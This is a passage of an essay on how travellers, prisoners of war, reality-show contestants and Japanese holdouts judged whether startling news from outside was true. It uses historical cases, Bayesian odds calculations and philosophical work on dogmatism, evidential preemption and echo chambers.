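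None of these accounts mentions anyone doubting the news. Shackleton chose the extracts in *South*, and by 1919 he might have left out a man who had refused to believe in poison gas. But Hurley wrote within a day of the rescue, and he sounds impatient to start reading.

### Why they believed it

The men on Elephant Island heard that the war was still going on from their leader, Shackleton, who had left in April to fetch help and had returned with it. By contrast, the Japanese government did not send Onoda a messenger he would accept until 1974. Shackleton had heard the news from Sorlle, an acquaintance who was also a neutral, as was the English captain who convinced the *Shenandoah*'s officers. Neither Sorlle nor Shackleton had anything to gain by lying about the war.

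Recognition is less dependable than it sounds, though. When Worsley went back by ship to collect the three men still on the other side of South Georgia, they took him for one of the whalers, because he had washed and shaved since leaving them only days before. They wondered aloud why none of their own party had come, but got into the boat anyway, which suggests they would have gone with a friendly stranger almost as readily.

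The men also had very little to lose at the time by believing the news. Nobody had to lay down a weapon or walk towards people who had been shooting at him, and nobody had done anything during the missing months that would be a crime if the news were true. Sorlle gave his visitors coffee, cakes and a bath, and would have done so whatever they thought about the war.

According to *The Final Phase*, a chapter of Shackleton's *South*, practically every member of the expedition went on to serve in the war. Of the 53 who came back from the Antarctic, three had died in the war and five had been wounded by the time Shackleton wrote. Timothy McCarthy, who had sailed with him to South Georgia, died at his gun in the English Channel. Alfred Cheetham, one of the men from Elephant Island, drowned when a torpedo hit his ship a few weeks before the Armistice. Even a man who dreaded the trenches and wished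 the news of the war were false would have had no reason to think that Shackleton had made it up, and refusing to believe it would not have kept him out of the army.

### Twenty-five days in the Grand Canyon

A group of rafters who came off the Colorado River in March 2020 took a little longer to believe the news. KUER's *Colorado River Rafters Were Unaware Of Pandemic, Other News* (2020) reports that more than a dozen people set out through the Grand Canyon on 19 February, with no phone signal or internet, and finished on 14 March. While they were away, the coronavirus became a pandemic and Italy locked down. Newser's *Rafters on 25-Day River Trip Come Back to a Pandemic* adds that they had a satellite phone but used it only to send a few one-way texts, and heard nothing from other travellers.

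A worker from the rafting company met them at the shore and asked whether they had heard from anybody. When they said no, he told them what had happened. "Half of us thought he was joking," said Zach Edler, a rafting guide and schoolteacher in the party.

The suspicion was reasonable, because the worker's story resembled a common joke among rafters. Patrick Keogh, who finished a different Grand Canyon trip that spring, recalled in Always Mountain Time's *Steamboat rafters return to different world after 3-week raft trip during outbreak* that rafters always joke about coming out to find a nuclear war going on.

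Like Shackleton, some of the rafters had guessed wrong before they left. They knew about the virus in February, and The Independent reported that one of them, Mason Thomas, had thought, "Maybe it won't be there when I get back."

Edler stopped doubting later that day, when the party came within range of a phone mast and calls and texts flooded in. The first message Thomas saw was from his mother, telling him to call her at once, according to *OC woman, boyfriend learned of pandemic after returning from 25-day river-rafting trip* (Bartley, 2020). Although the people calling and texting had mostly learned about the pandemic from the same news media, their messages could settle the doubt because they were independent of the man on the shore, who could not have recruited them all for a joke. The rafters received this evidence on their drive home, without having to decide whether to look for it.

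### How much a long absence helps

The rafters had been gone for less than a month and Shackleton for about nineteen months without news, and this alone could account for much of the difference in how they reacted. Suppose that in any month there is a 5 per cent chance of an event so large that a returning traveller would struggle to believe it. The chance of at least one such event in $n$ months is

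$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which comes to about 62 per cent for nineteen months and 4 per cent for 25 days. Now suppose that both travellers hear startling news from the same man. He always passes on such news when it is true, and when nothing has happened he makes something up for a laugh one time in 24, so his story has a likelihood ratio of 24. The rafter started at odds of about 1 to 24 and is now at even odds. The explorer ends up about 98 per cent sure.

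The calculation works only if the traveller uses the right number of months. The diarist on the *Yelcho* compared his party to men waking from a long sleep, but they had kept diaries and knew the exact date. Rip Van Winkle, to whom *Harper's Weekly* compared Waddell, thinks he has slept for one night. For a single day the formula gives less than 0.2 per cent, and the same man's story would raise that only to about 4 per cent. In Washington Irving's tale, Rip walks into his village and tells a crowd of United States citizens that he is a loyal subject of King George.

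Knowing the date is not enough, however. Yokoi's dates were off by only half a year after 28 years, but he and Onoda each had a theory in which the war was still going on. Shackleton also had a theory, but he did not use it to judge whether Sorlle was telling the truth.

Accepting the news did not always change what people did. *Meet the outfitters welcoming Grand Canyon rafters to a COVID-19 reality* is the journalist Nick Mott's account of coming off the river on 26 March 2020 after eighteen days. Nate Alvord, who worked for the company that met Mott's group, told them to stand six feet apart. Mott writes that the seriousness took a while to sink in, and that all they wanted was a big group hug. Alvord said that many returning rafters asked whether there was still petrol and beer, and if there was, concluded that things had not changed much. His wife, Carolyn, who did the same job, found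 it hardest to get across that rafters should keep away from her because she might infect them.

### Contestants who had only the producers' word

The casts of the television show *Big Brother* had more reason for suspicion than the rafters. The producers shut them in a house, cut off all news and set them tasks to entertain the audience, so a fake catastrophe would have been plausible. Most of the German cast entered the house on 6 February 2020. On 17 March the host, Jochen Schropp, told them about the pandemic on live television, sitting beside a doctor behind a glass screen. According to AFP's *Tears, shock as German Big Brother cast learns about coronavirus crisis*, most sat in stunned silence and one burst into tears over her mother, who had a lung disease. They then watched news clips and video messages from their families.

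Neither AFP nor Hucal (2020), in *German cast of 'Big Brother' told about COVID-19 on live TV*, reports that anyone suspected a stunt, or that the producers took steps to rule one out. Some contestants may have had doubts that they did not voice on camera. Everything they saw that evening came through the producers, who could in principle have faked the clips and coached the relatives, as Onoda thought the Americans had done. But the show normally broke its news blackout only when a contestant's relative had died or been hurt, so the cast had reason to take an interruption seriously. Four contestants had also joined in early March, already knowing about the outbreak, on condition that they kept quiet about it. Once Schropp had spoken, the others could ask them about it.

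In Canada, the executive producer, Erin Brock, told the contestants about the pandemic over a loudspeaker. Brock began by reminding them that there had been a virus in China before they went into isolation, as quoted in The Logic's *Crew members on Big Brother Canada resign over COVID-19 fears*. Contestant Hira Deol asked whether major sports events were still taking place. Brock replied that every major league had shut down or postponed its games, Global News reported. This answer came from the same person as the announcement, so it did not independently confirm the news. But the cast had already wondered, before anyone told them about the pandemic, why they could no longer hear the studio audience, according to *Big Brother Contestants Around The World Are Learning About Coronavirus* (Carlisle, 2020). One had thought that the house might now be soundproof.

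## Prisoners who heard the news from their captors

Unlike the *Big Brother* contestants, who depended for news on producers who meant them no harm, American prisoners of war in North Vietnam got most of their news from captors who wanted to wear down their morale. They were in the position Onoda wrongly believed he was in, with an enemy choosing what they read and heard. *Honor Bound* (Rochester and Kiley, 1998), the US Defense Department's official history, counts fewer than 800 American prisoners in the whole war, most of them aircrew. According to Time's *P.O.W.S*, the average man released in 1973 had been away for four years, and a few for more than eight.

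### Loudspeakers, letters and new arrivals

Late in 1965 the North Vietnamese began installing loudspeakers in the camps, and these eventually ran for up to five hours a day. They carried English-language broadcasts meant for American troops in the South, read by women the prisoners called Hanoi Hannah. Camp officers also forced prisoners to read the news. Two air force captains, Warren Lilly and Richard Bolstad, read it in comic accents and called the North Vietnamese president "Horseshit Minh", which made it clear to listeners that they didn't believe the script.

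Interrogators lectured the men on American decline, and camp reading rooms offered communist newspapers and a few carefully edited American magazines. Officials held back much of the mail from home, but the prisoners noticed that bad news usually got through. Everett Alvarez, the longest-held pilot in the North, heard nothing from his wife for two years. On Christmas Day 1971, he received a letter in which his mother told him that his wife had left him.

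Some news got past the censors because only the prisoner receiving it would understand it. Around Christmas 1967 James Mulligan received a letter in which his wife mentioned a trip to "visit mutual friends" in Washington. He understood that she had received his letter of the previous Christmas and taken it to the Navy. Dave Carey noticed that only his mother was signing his parents' letters, and he worried for a long time before confirming that his father had died in 1969.

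The American military could also signal to the prisoners from the air. *Intelligence Support to Communications with US POWs in Vietnam* (Peterson and Taylor, 2016) describes two reconnaissance planes flying over Hanoi faster than sound at exactly noon on 2 and 4 May 1972, with their sonic booms 15 seconds apart. It connects the flights with an escape plan the prisoners had proposed to Washington. An enemy who did not know the code would have had no reason to make two booms at that interval.

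Newly captured men were the best source of news because they had read uncensored reports until the day they were shot down. John McCain, a navy pilot and later a senator, recalled in an article reprinted by Flagstaff Business News that prisoners pressed newcomers for information while the new men were still struggling to take in their capture. But few newcomers arrived between November 1968, when the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam, and the end of 1971. Over 100 arrived in 1972.

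Prisoners did not automatically trust a newcomer. When the North Vietnamese put Porter Halyburton, a white navy lieutenant, in a cell with Fred Cherry, a black air force major, Cherry suspected him of being a French spy. Halyburton did not know that the Air Force had black pilots. But cellmates could question each other for weeks, which they could not do with a leaflet, and the two men became close friends.

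### Believing the opposite

The prisoners interpreted the news by "180 degree decoding", their name for believing the exact opposite of what their captors told them. Jerry Coffee, a navy pilot, thought the North Vietnamese made up for serious setbacks by inventing bigger victories. A favourite joke among the men was that the Vietnamese people had "suffered another great victory".

If Coffee was right, the method worked for battle reports. Suppose the camp radio announced a huge victory in six weeks out of ten when the war was going badly for Hanoi, and in three out of ten when it was going well. An announcement would then be twice as likely when the war was going badly, so a listener should take it as a sign of trouble for Hanoi.

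Believing the opposite of what the captors said could fail badly for other news. McCain said the captors told the prisoners about the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy on the days they happened. A prisoner who believed the opposite would have thought both men were still alive. Cherry's captors also told him that black people were being slaughtered in the streets after King's death. There had been riots, but not a massacre on that scale, so he would have been wrong to either accept or reject the whole report.

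Believing the opposite of what the captors announced makes sense only if they were less likely to announce something when it was true than when it was false. They had little reason to hold back real bad news from America, since it saved them from having to invent any. If they announced a real disaster nine times in ten, and made one up four times in ten when nothing had happened, an announcement was 2.25 times as likely when the disaster was real. A prisoner who began at even odds should then have been about 69 per cent sure that it had happened, which is too low for confidence but still favours believing the news over disbelieving it.

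In practice the men judged reports more carefully than the name of their method suggests. In 1968 eleven prisoners in an isolated compound, nicknamed Alcatraz, heard on the camp radio that North Vietnam had released some Americans early. The news might tempt others to cooperate, so the captors had an obvious motive to broadcast it. But it was true, and the men took it seriously enough to debate whether a prisoner could honourably accept release. James Stockdale, the senior officer, drew up a policy and eventually got it to the other camps. The policy would have done almost no harm if the report had been false.

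### Protest at home

The captors made sure the prisoners heard about the antiwar movement. In the spring of 1966 they showed some prisoners a film of University of California students marching with the flags of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. They also played taped appeals by American opponents of the war.

Nick Rowe, an army officer held by the Viet Cong in South Vietnam, said he could disregard what the Vietnamese wrote themselves but found it much harder to ignore quotations from American senators and from magazines such as *Newsweek* and *Time*. The distinction was reasonable, because inventing a quotation from a named source is risky when the next man captured may have read what the source actually said.

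Even captors who invented nothing could mislead prisoners by choosing what to quote. In a country of 200 million people, a broadcaster looking for protests could have found one on most days, whether a twentieth of the population opposed the war or half of it did. The prisoners could therefore learn from the steady reports that protests were happening, but very little about how many Americans agreed with the protesters.

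McCain thought the captors wanted to convince the prisoners that America had become a different country and forgotten them. The men captured in 1972 could check both claims. They confirmed that the peace movement had become powerful, and many of them were more cynical about the war than the men shot down in the 1960s. But they also reported that the government and much of the public were pressing hard for the prisoners' release. This thrilled the longer-held prisoners, who were less pleased to hear about miniskirts and long hair.

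### The Moon landing

On 20 July 1969 two American astronauts walked on the Moon. Most of the prisoners were fliers who admired the astronauts, so their captors had good reason not to tell them about the landing. The prisoners' accounts of how they found out differ, and most were given decades later. Several may be right, since the men were held in different camps and cells.

McCain learned of the Moon landing years after it happened, from an antiwar speech that Hanoi Hannah played. The speaker remarked in passing that President Nixon could put a man on the Moon but could not end the war, and all the prisoners noticed. HistoryNet reports that Radio Hanoi made similar remarks around the time of the landing, including one that the Americans could send a man to the Moon and back but not bring their troops home. The prisoners who heard these remarks could not be sure they were true.

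American prisoners in North Vietnam who learned of the moon landing from a captor's remark could have been fairly sure it was true, because Hanoi had nothing to gain by inventing an American triumph. Suppose a prisoner thought there was a 1 in 3 chance that the landing had happened, since President Kennedy had promised one by the end of the decade. If it had happened, the chance of a captor letting it slip might be 1 in 10. If it had not, the chance of such a remark might be 1 in 1,000. The remark would then be 100 times as likely if the landing had happened, so hearing it would raise the prisoner's probability from 33 per cent to 98 per cent.

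He should also have concluded little from silence. On the same figures, the captors would say nothing nine times in ten even if the landing had happened, so hearing nothing lowers his probability of a landing only from 33 per cent to 31.

Onoda also believed some of what he read and heard on the radio, but only the parts that fitted his belief that the war was still on. The prisoners did better when they asked whether their captors would have said something if it were false. An enemy might admit something true to gain trust for a later lie, so an admission is good evidence only for what it admits. Even if the North Vietnamese had planned this, they would hardly have started with news that delighted several hundred captured pilots.

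Guards pushed an article from Tass, the Soviet news agency, under the cell door of Charlie Plumb, a navy pilot. As he remembered it, the Soviets boasted that their craft had brought back samples from the Moon and that, unlike the Americans, they had not needed to put a man aboard. Plumb inferred that Americans had landed on the Moon. The first Soviet probe to return samples flew in September 1970, so he was reading the article more than a year after the landing. He tapped the passage word for word through the wall to the next cell, without his interpretation. This let the men there judge it for themselves, and they drew the same conclusion.

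Other prisoners saw pictures of the Moon landing. Mike McGrath remembered that in about late 1969 somebody received a package containing a sugar packet with a picture of Neil Armstrong on the Moon. John Borling, an air force pilot, was left alone and tied up during a torture session in about June 1970. He worked himself loose, searched a desk for letters and found envelopes with a stamp showing a man on the Moon. The guards beat him nearly unconscious, but he got back to his cell and tapped out, "We own the moon."

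Tom Moe also learned of the moon landing from a stamp, on a letter that censors had heavily cut. According to News 5 Cleveland's *How news of Apollo 11 mission traveled*, his captors had already told the prisoners that the mission had failed. They would probably have said this either way, so their statement was almost no evidence of what had happened. McCain, who was in the next cell in July 1969 according to the same report, remembered that the captors did not mention the landing. One of the two may have misremembered, or different officers may have told them different things.

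In late December 1968, seven months before the Moon landing, James Warner and his cellmates came to believe that Americans had already landed. The Washington Examiner's *From the Moon to Hanoi* (2009) quotes his account of the morning when the loudspeaker picked up the BBC from Hong Kong, apparently by accident. The announcer said that nobody before these American astronauts had ever felt the pull of "another celestial body", and then the sound cut out. He was describing Apollo 8, which flew around the Moon without landing.

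An hour later Captain Kenneth Fisher saw the Moon on his way to wash and saluted it, and the others did the same. When an officer demanded an explanation, Fisher told him that the Moon now belonged to America but that Vietnam could keep using it to time the lunar new year. The salute spread through the camp.

The BBC report was accurate, came from a friendly source and was not aimed at the prisoners. They misunderstood it because they had only one sentence and were already expecting a landing. Any remarks they heard on Radio Hanoi the following July would have seemed to confirm their mistake. New prisoners eventually corrected them. The Washington Examiner dates this correction to 1973, but most of the prisoners captured late in the war arrived in 1972.

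### The announcement of peace

By January 1973 the prisoners had good reasons to expect release. American B-52s had bombed Hanoi for eleven days in December, and crewmen shot down in the raids told the other prisoners that the end was near. In the last week of January the North Vietnamese left the lights on at night on Hanoi's weather and communications towers. This would have been dangerous if they had expected the bombers to return, whereas a false announcement would have carried no risk.

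The two sides signed a peace agreement on 27 January, and within days the captors gave each prisoner a copy and a release schedule. Many of the men were still wary because they had been disappointed so often. Alvarez thought everything seemed right this time, but he told Coffee, "I'll believe it when I see it." According to Rochester and Kiley, the news sank in only when the prisoners lined up in military formation behind their senior officers and the guards did not object.

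Alvarez lost very little by doubting the news, because he did not have to act on it and the plane would take him home whether or not he believed it.

Newcomers and letters had probably corrected most of the prisoners' larger mistakes about the outside world before their release. The prisoners were less successful at predicting when that would be. Optimists set dates for going home after the bombing halt, the 1968 election and each hopeful turn in the peace talks, and were wrong each time.

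The prisoners' information about one another was also out of date. Colonel John Flynn, one of the most senior officers, gave the captors a list of 73 sick or injured men who should go home first. It included Ron Storz, whom the others had last heard from in December 1969. The North Vietnamese later said that he had died in April 1970. Flynn may have suspected that Storz was dead and wanted to make the captors account for him.

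The prisoners had dealt well with some of the gaps in their knowledge. They taught each other history and languages without books, and when nobody could settle a question, they agreed on a guess and called it a "Hanoi fact". One was that the French word for "car" is masculine, which they accepted until somebody could check. It is feminine, but they had made the mistake easy to correct by labelling it a guess.

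The ten prisoners captured in Laos had more reason to distrust the news. A Vietnamese officer told them that the peace agreement did not apply to them, and their names were not on the original release list. They didn't learn until March that they were going home too.

### Japanese prisoners in August 1945

The Allies had captured between 35,000 and 50,000 Japanese servicemen by the time Japan surrendered. According to The World War II Multimedia Database, the news deeply upset the prisoners on Guam, though many had already begun to think that Japan might lose. That month, Yokoi and his companions heard a similar announcement from a loudspeaker elsewhere on the island and refused to believe it.

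The prisoners already knew that the Americans would not kill them, and they did not have to leave a hiding place to act on the news. The Americans had taken only 87 prisoners in the three weeks of the main battle, but had 1,250 by the end of August 1945. New prisoners from the jungle knew nothing about events in Japan, but they could confirm that no Japanese army was still fighting on Guam. Those who had surrendered voluntarily may also have been more willing than Yokoi to believe that Japan had been defeated.

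Some people held in camps still doubted or denied that Japan had lost. *Account of Uprising in Internment Camp* is the recollection of a Japanese woman who had nursed soldiers and then worked in a camp hospital alongside British and Indian nurses. The internees had split into a Victory Group and a Defeated Group, much like the immigrants in Brazil, and each group sent the hospital workers a letter. The Victory Group wrote that Japan had won and that news of its defeat was enemy propaganda, while the Defeated Group wrote that Japan had surrendered unconditionally. She and her colleagues had too little information to judge between them. One day the Victory Group attacked the others with bamboo sticks, and soldiers came into the camp and opened fire.

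She did have one reason to lean towards the Defeated Group. Its members were risking a beating to admit something painful, while the Victory Group was telling her what nearly every Japanese person in the camp must have hoped was true. The Defeated Group might have been trying to please the guards, but few people would invent their own country's defeat for that.

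## Why more messages did not help

When nobody came out of the forest on Lubang, the searchers usually tried again with more leaflets, letters and loudspeakers. Onoda received far more evidence that the war was over than most of the soldiers who surrendered in 1945, but for decades it hardly changed his mind.

### Ten leaflets or one visit

Take a soldier who puts the odds that the war is over at 1 to 99, a probability of 1 per cent. He thinks he is twice as likely to find any given leaflet if the war is over as if it is not, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule each leaflet doubles his odds. After ten leaflets they are

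$$\frac{1}{99}\times 2^{10}=\frac{1024}{99}$$

which is a probability of about 91 per cent.

This assumes that the leaflets are independent, meaning that if he already knew whether the war was over, finding one leaflet would not change his estimate of the chance of finding the next. Ten leaflets from one campaign are not independent. They have a common source, so they are all genuine or all fake, and in either case he expects the other nine once he has found one. His odds that the war is over therefore stay at 2 to 99, a probability of about 2 per cent, however many more leaflets from that campaign he finds.

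Now suppose he finds no leaflets but has a visitor whose arrival he thinks is a thousand times more likely if the war is over than if it is still going on. His odds that the war is over rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is about 91 per cent again. The figure of a thousand assumes that the enemy could hardly have staged the visit.

He does not even have to be sure that the leaflets share a source. Suppose he thinks it 90 per cent likely that they are independent, and that he has a 0.9 chance of finding each one if the war is over and 0.45 if it is not. His chance of finding all ten is then

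$$0.9\times 0.9^{10}+0.1\times 0.9\approx 0.404$$

if the war is over, and

$$0.9\times 0.45^{10}+0.1\times 0.45\approx 0.045$$

if it is not. The ratio is about 9, which brings him only to 8 per cent. Ten separate fakes would be an extraordinary coincidence, so if the war is still on, the leaflets almost certainly came from one campaign. A 10 per cent suspicion of a common source is enough to explain them away.

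In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2020) borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who looks through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as a further reason to believe the headline. Onoda's group made the opposite mistake with the letters of 1952, treating separate witnesses as copies of one another. One plane had dropped all the letters, but different families had written them. An enemy would have had to forge or extort each letter separately, so each one should have given the group some further reason to believe the news.

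### What a rejected message does to its source

A soldier who weighs a leaflet is also judging whoever wrote it. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a model in which a hearer does both at once. In a simple version, a reliable source announces peace only if there is peace, while what an unreliable source says has nothing to do with the truth. Write $r$ for the probability that the source is reliable, and $a$ for the chance that an unreliable one would announce peace anyway. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is

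$$\frac{r+a(1-r)}{a(1-r)}$$

If the soldier thinks the source is as likely to be honest as not, and that an enemy propagandist would certainly announce peace, then $r$ is 1/2, $a$ is 1 and the ratio is 2, the same as for the leaflet above. He starts with four possibilities.

| Possibility | Before the leaflet | Would the source announce peace? | After the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over, honest source | 0.5% | Yes | 1% |
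| War over, propagandist | 0.5% | Yes | 1% |
| War on, honest source | 49.5% | No | 0% |
| War on, propagandist | 49.5% | Yes | 98% |

His probability of peace rises from 1 per cent to about 2, while his probability that the source is honest falls from 50 per cent to about 1. He has learned very little about the war, but he thinks he has learned that the leaflet's author is dishonest. A second leaflet from the same author changes neither probability, because the author would repeat the announcement in all three of the remaining cases.

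In this model, a report makes its source more credible only if the hearer already thought the content was more likely to be true than an unreliable source was to report it. A man who is certain that the enemy would announce peace whether or not it was true will therefore never trust a source more for announcing it. Radio Hanoi's remarks about the Moon landing easily met the condition, because the American prisoners thought a landing quite possible and had no reason to expect their captors to invent one.

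So far the soldier has made no mistake. He makes one if he remembers judging the source a liar but forgets why. He distrusted the source because he believed the war was on, so using that distrust to defend the belief is circular. If the thousand-to-one visitor now arrives, his probability of peace should rise to about 95 per cent, and his trust in the author of the leaflet should recover to about 48 per cent. But if he treats the 1 per cent as a settled fact about anybody who announces peace, the next messenger's word has a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, and he would need almost 400 such messengers to reach even odds.

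Later models, such as Erik Olsson's, also let a hearer suspect that a source is wrong more often than chance. Endre Begby argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022) that people can reasonably suspect this of their political opponents. People have to choose whom to learn from, and they can only base that choice on what they already have good reason to believe. Someone who disagrees with them on one subject after another comes to look systematically wrong, and hearing that person's opinion then makes them surer of their own. The American prisoners who practised "180 degree decoding" treated the camp radio this way.

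Begby assumes that the starting belief is justified. Onoda's belief that Japan was at war was both justified and true in 1944. But a man who picks his sources by whether they agree with a belief has no good way to find out when that belief stops being true.

### Moving out of earshot

By 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke had found an argument whose steps each look harmless but whose conclusion seems to recommend ignoring evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the steps from the version he published in 2011. The argument can be applied to a soldier who knows that the war is on. If the war is on, any evidence that it is over is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion. The soldier can work this out, so he knows that any such evidence is misleading. If he accepted it, he would lose a true belief, which he wants above all to avoid. He should therefore resolve now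 not to let any future evidence of peace influence him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, most philosophers accepted Gilbert Harman's reply that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The soldier may know today that a leaflet announcing peace would be misleading. But once he has read a convincing one, he may no longer know that the war is on, and then he has lost his reason for dismissing the leaflet. Kripke answered that a quick-thinking dogmatist would take steps beforehand to avoid ever seeing the evidence.

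Onoda and Kozuka did almost exactly this in 1959, when they moved to the south of Lubang to get away from the loudspeakers. But Kripke's argument cannot justify them, because it starts from knowledge and nobody can know something false. Biro (2022), in *“Dogmatism” and Dogmatism*, thinks this removes the paradox. People cannot directly tell whether they know something, so they can act only on whether they think they know it. A man who merely thinks he knows that the war is still on cannot conclude that all evidence of peace is misleading.

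Biro accepts that people may dismiss some evidence without investigating it. Someone who watches a magician pull a rabbit out of a hat need not wonder whether it really came from nowhere. Onoda dismissed the search parties' evidence as trickery in much the same way. He had better grounds for this in 1945 than in 1959, by which time they had shown him family photographs that an enemy could hardly have obtained.

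The argument has a more basic problem when applied to holdouts. Japan was at war in December 1944, and that will always be true, so Onoda could safely have ignored any evidence against it. But "Japan is at war today" is a different claim each day, so however well he knew it in 1944, that knowledge gave him no right to ignore evidence about 1959.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that gathering evidence maximises expected value as long as doing so involves almost no risk or other loss. Gathering evidence is often dangerous for a man in hiding, so Good's result supports Onoda's decision to keep his distance from the loudspeakers. But it gives him no reason to avoid listening when he could do so safely from cover.

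### The general's warning

A speaker can also weaken contrary evidence by predicting it. Begby called this evidential preemption in a 2021 paper of the same name, and its standard form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". As Butzer (2024) explains the argument in *Against Evidential Preemption*, anyone with good reason to trust a speaker about p also has reason to trust the speaker's view of the evidence about p. When the opponents do say q, the hearer already expects it, so it should barely change what he thinks. Begby claims that the hearer can be rational in discounting what they say, as well as psychologically inclined to do so.

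Butzer replies that the warning is itself evidence. If a stranger in the street says that it is two o'clock but that other people may say four, a sensible person becomes less sure that it is two. A law professor's warning about rival views carries more weight, but only because the hearer already trusts the professor more than most rivals and would discount them without any warning. The predicted disagreement may not change his mind when it arrives, because he should already have taken it into account when he heard the warning.

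The philosopher Thomas Kelly had raised a related objection. In his example, two equally good experts each warn a listener against the other, and a coin toss decides which one he meets first. It would be absurd for his opinion to depend on the toss. Begby accepts this, but maintains that a warning can still work when the listener has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about the other's credentials.

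When Onoda left for Lubang, he trusted the general who had warned him that the army might take years to come back, and he had no reason to trust anyone who might contradict the general. Neither the American landing nor the long wait later surprised him.

Butzer's objection seems right. A general who talks of coming back in five years has admitted that he may lose the Philippines in the meantime. Onoda should have become less confident of victory as soon as he heard this. He could then reasonably have taken the American landing calmly, but there is little sign that the general's words ever made him less confident.

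The general's recorded words also do not mention announcements of peace. They help explain why the occupation of Lubang did not trouble Onoda, but he must have had other reasons for rejecting the leaflets. He may have been warned about fake messages in general during his propaganda training, but the accounts of his orders include no specific warning that the enemy would announce a false peace.

### The echo chamber in São Paulo

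The Japanese immigrants in Brazil fit Nguyen's account better than any group of soldiers does. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble do not hear outside voices, usually because nobody has thought to include them. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to the missing information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, particularly if the members expected outsiders to lie.

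Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, an online conspiracy theory about captive children in a pizza restaurant. A believer went there with a rifle, found no children and surrendered to the police. Other members of his forum decided he was a paid actor. Onoda's group had reacted similarly to Akatsu, who also went to look and reported back.

Brazil's wartime bans had created something close to an information bubble, and for a few days the broadcast of Japan's surrender seemed to burst it. But isolation was not the whole problem. Many people soon came to see anyone who accepted the defeat as a dupe or a traitor, and after that even the Emperor's edict did not persuade them. This distrust explains why Colonel Wakiyama's rank did not help him better than Kripke's or Begby's argument does, because he had made himself an outsider by accepting the defeat.

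Nguyen thinks that people in an echo chamber can reason carefully and still be stuck, especially if they grew up in it. Someone raised to distrust all outsiders will check new sources against what he already believes and judge them unreliable. Nguyen describes a way out, the "social epistemic reboot", in which a person suspends all his beliefs and starts again, trusting every source equally at first. His real-life example is Derek Black, who was raised by a neo-Nazi father to lead the movement and took years to change after leaving it.

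The immigrants seem to have changed their minds much faster than this, mostly by the end of 1946. Since they can hardly all have rebuilt their beliefs from nothing that quickly, many must have found an easier way to change their minds.

Nguyen mentions that evidence people gather for themselves does not require trust in others. The believers who went to Santos to meet the Japanese ships could see that the harbour was empty. Many explained it away at first, but the rumours kept promising things that people could check. An echo chamber is probably harder to leave when its members believe claims they cannot check for themselves.

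### "I can't afford to doubt"

The explanations so far assume that holdouts did their best with poor information. A rival explanation is that people disbelieve whatever would be painful to admit. If the war was over, Onoda had been killing farmers in peacetime, and the families at Santos had sold their land for nothing. Fear of facing such facts could make holdouts disbelieve the news, as well as keep them in hiding.

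The most famous evidence for this comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the group before it began. The saucers did not come. In the early hours of the 21st, Martin reported another message, which said the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light.

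According to the book, believers who had avoided reporters now telephoned them, and held their beliefs more firmly than before. The book explains this by cognitive dissonance, the theory that Shoji applies to the immigrants in Brazil, and argues that the believers were seeking converts to ease their discomfort. One follower, a physician named Charles Laughead, revealed a motive for his belief when he told Riecken that night, "I can't afford to doubt." He had lost his job over the prophecy.

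Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar and not the philosopher of the same name, has since read Festinger's newly unsealed papers. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he found that the group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Martin had sent her messages to anyone who seemed interested, and Laughead had published the prophecy in a magazine. The group dissolved soon after the failure. In 1955 Martin told another magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled neither describe nor defend the prediction.

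The researchers had also interfered a great deal. The group took Riecken for a spiritual authority, called him Brother Henry, and looked to him for messages. On the night of the 20th he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why the saucers had not come and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead gave his speech in reply, and may have meant every word of it. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message cancelling the flood.

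Most later studies of other groups did not find the effect. Kelly cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions generally weakened conviction or recruitment.

Kelly goes too far in concluding that every major claim in the book is false. By Kelly's own account, members defended the prophecy for several days after it failed, and there is no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. They and Martin went on believing in messages from space. Kelly does not count this as belief surviving disproof, since they had held such beliefs before the prophecy, and that seems fair. SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, quotes The Debrief's report that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings overturn dissonance theory. The theory does not depend on this one case, but the case can no longer serve as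 evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens belief.

Kelly also argues that scholars overestimate how well belief survives failure because groups that survive are easier to find and study. The same bias applies to holdouts. Nearly all the Japanese soldiers overseas had learned that surrender was a disgrace, and many had lost friends in the war, yet only a tiny fraction held out. If a painful loss were enough to make people reject the news, far more would have held out. The pain of admitting defeat may do more to explain why a few men went on for so long.

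### How to tell distrust from motive

Both explanations predict that a holdout will reject a leaflet, but they differ on what would change his mind. If he distrusts his sources, he should accept the news from a better source, even if believing it has become more dangerous. If he is protecting himself, he should find the same leaflets more convincing once he has a pardon he trusts.

The closest case to such an experiment is the *Shenandoah*'s meeting with an English captain, whose news the officers believed even though it exposed them to a charge of piracy. This suggests that they had distrusted their earlier sources, but they had also left the whaling grounds by then, so the change of source may not be why they believed him. In June, Whittle and Lining had read the same newspapers on the same ship and faced much the same danger, but only Whittle rejected the news. Neither explanation accounts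 for this unless the two men also differed in some other way.

Asking a holdout in advance what would convince him would also help. Someone who only wants to keep his belief will probably change the conditions whenever somebody meets them. Onoda named Major Taniguchi as the person who could convince him, and kept his word when Taniguchi came. But by then he was already almost certain that the war was over, so his honesty in 1974 is weak evidence of how he would have answered in 1954.

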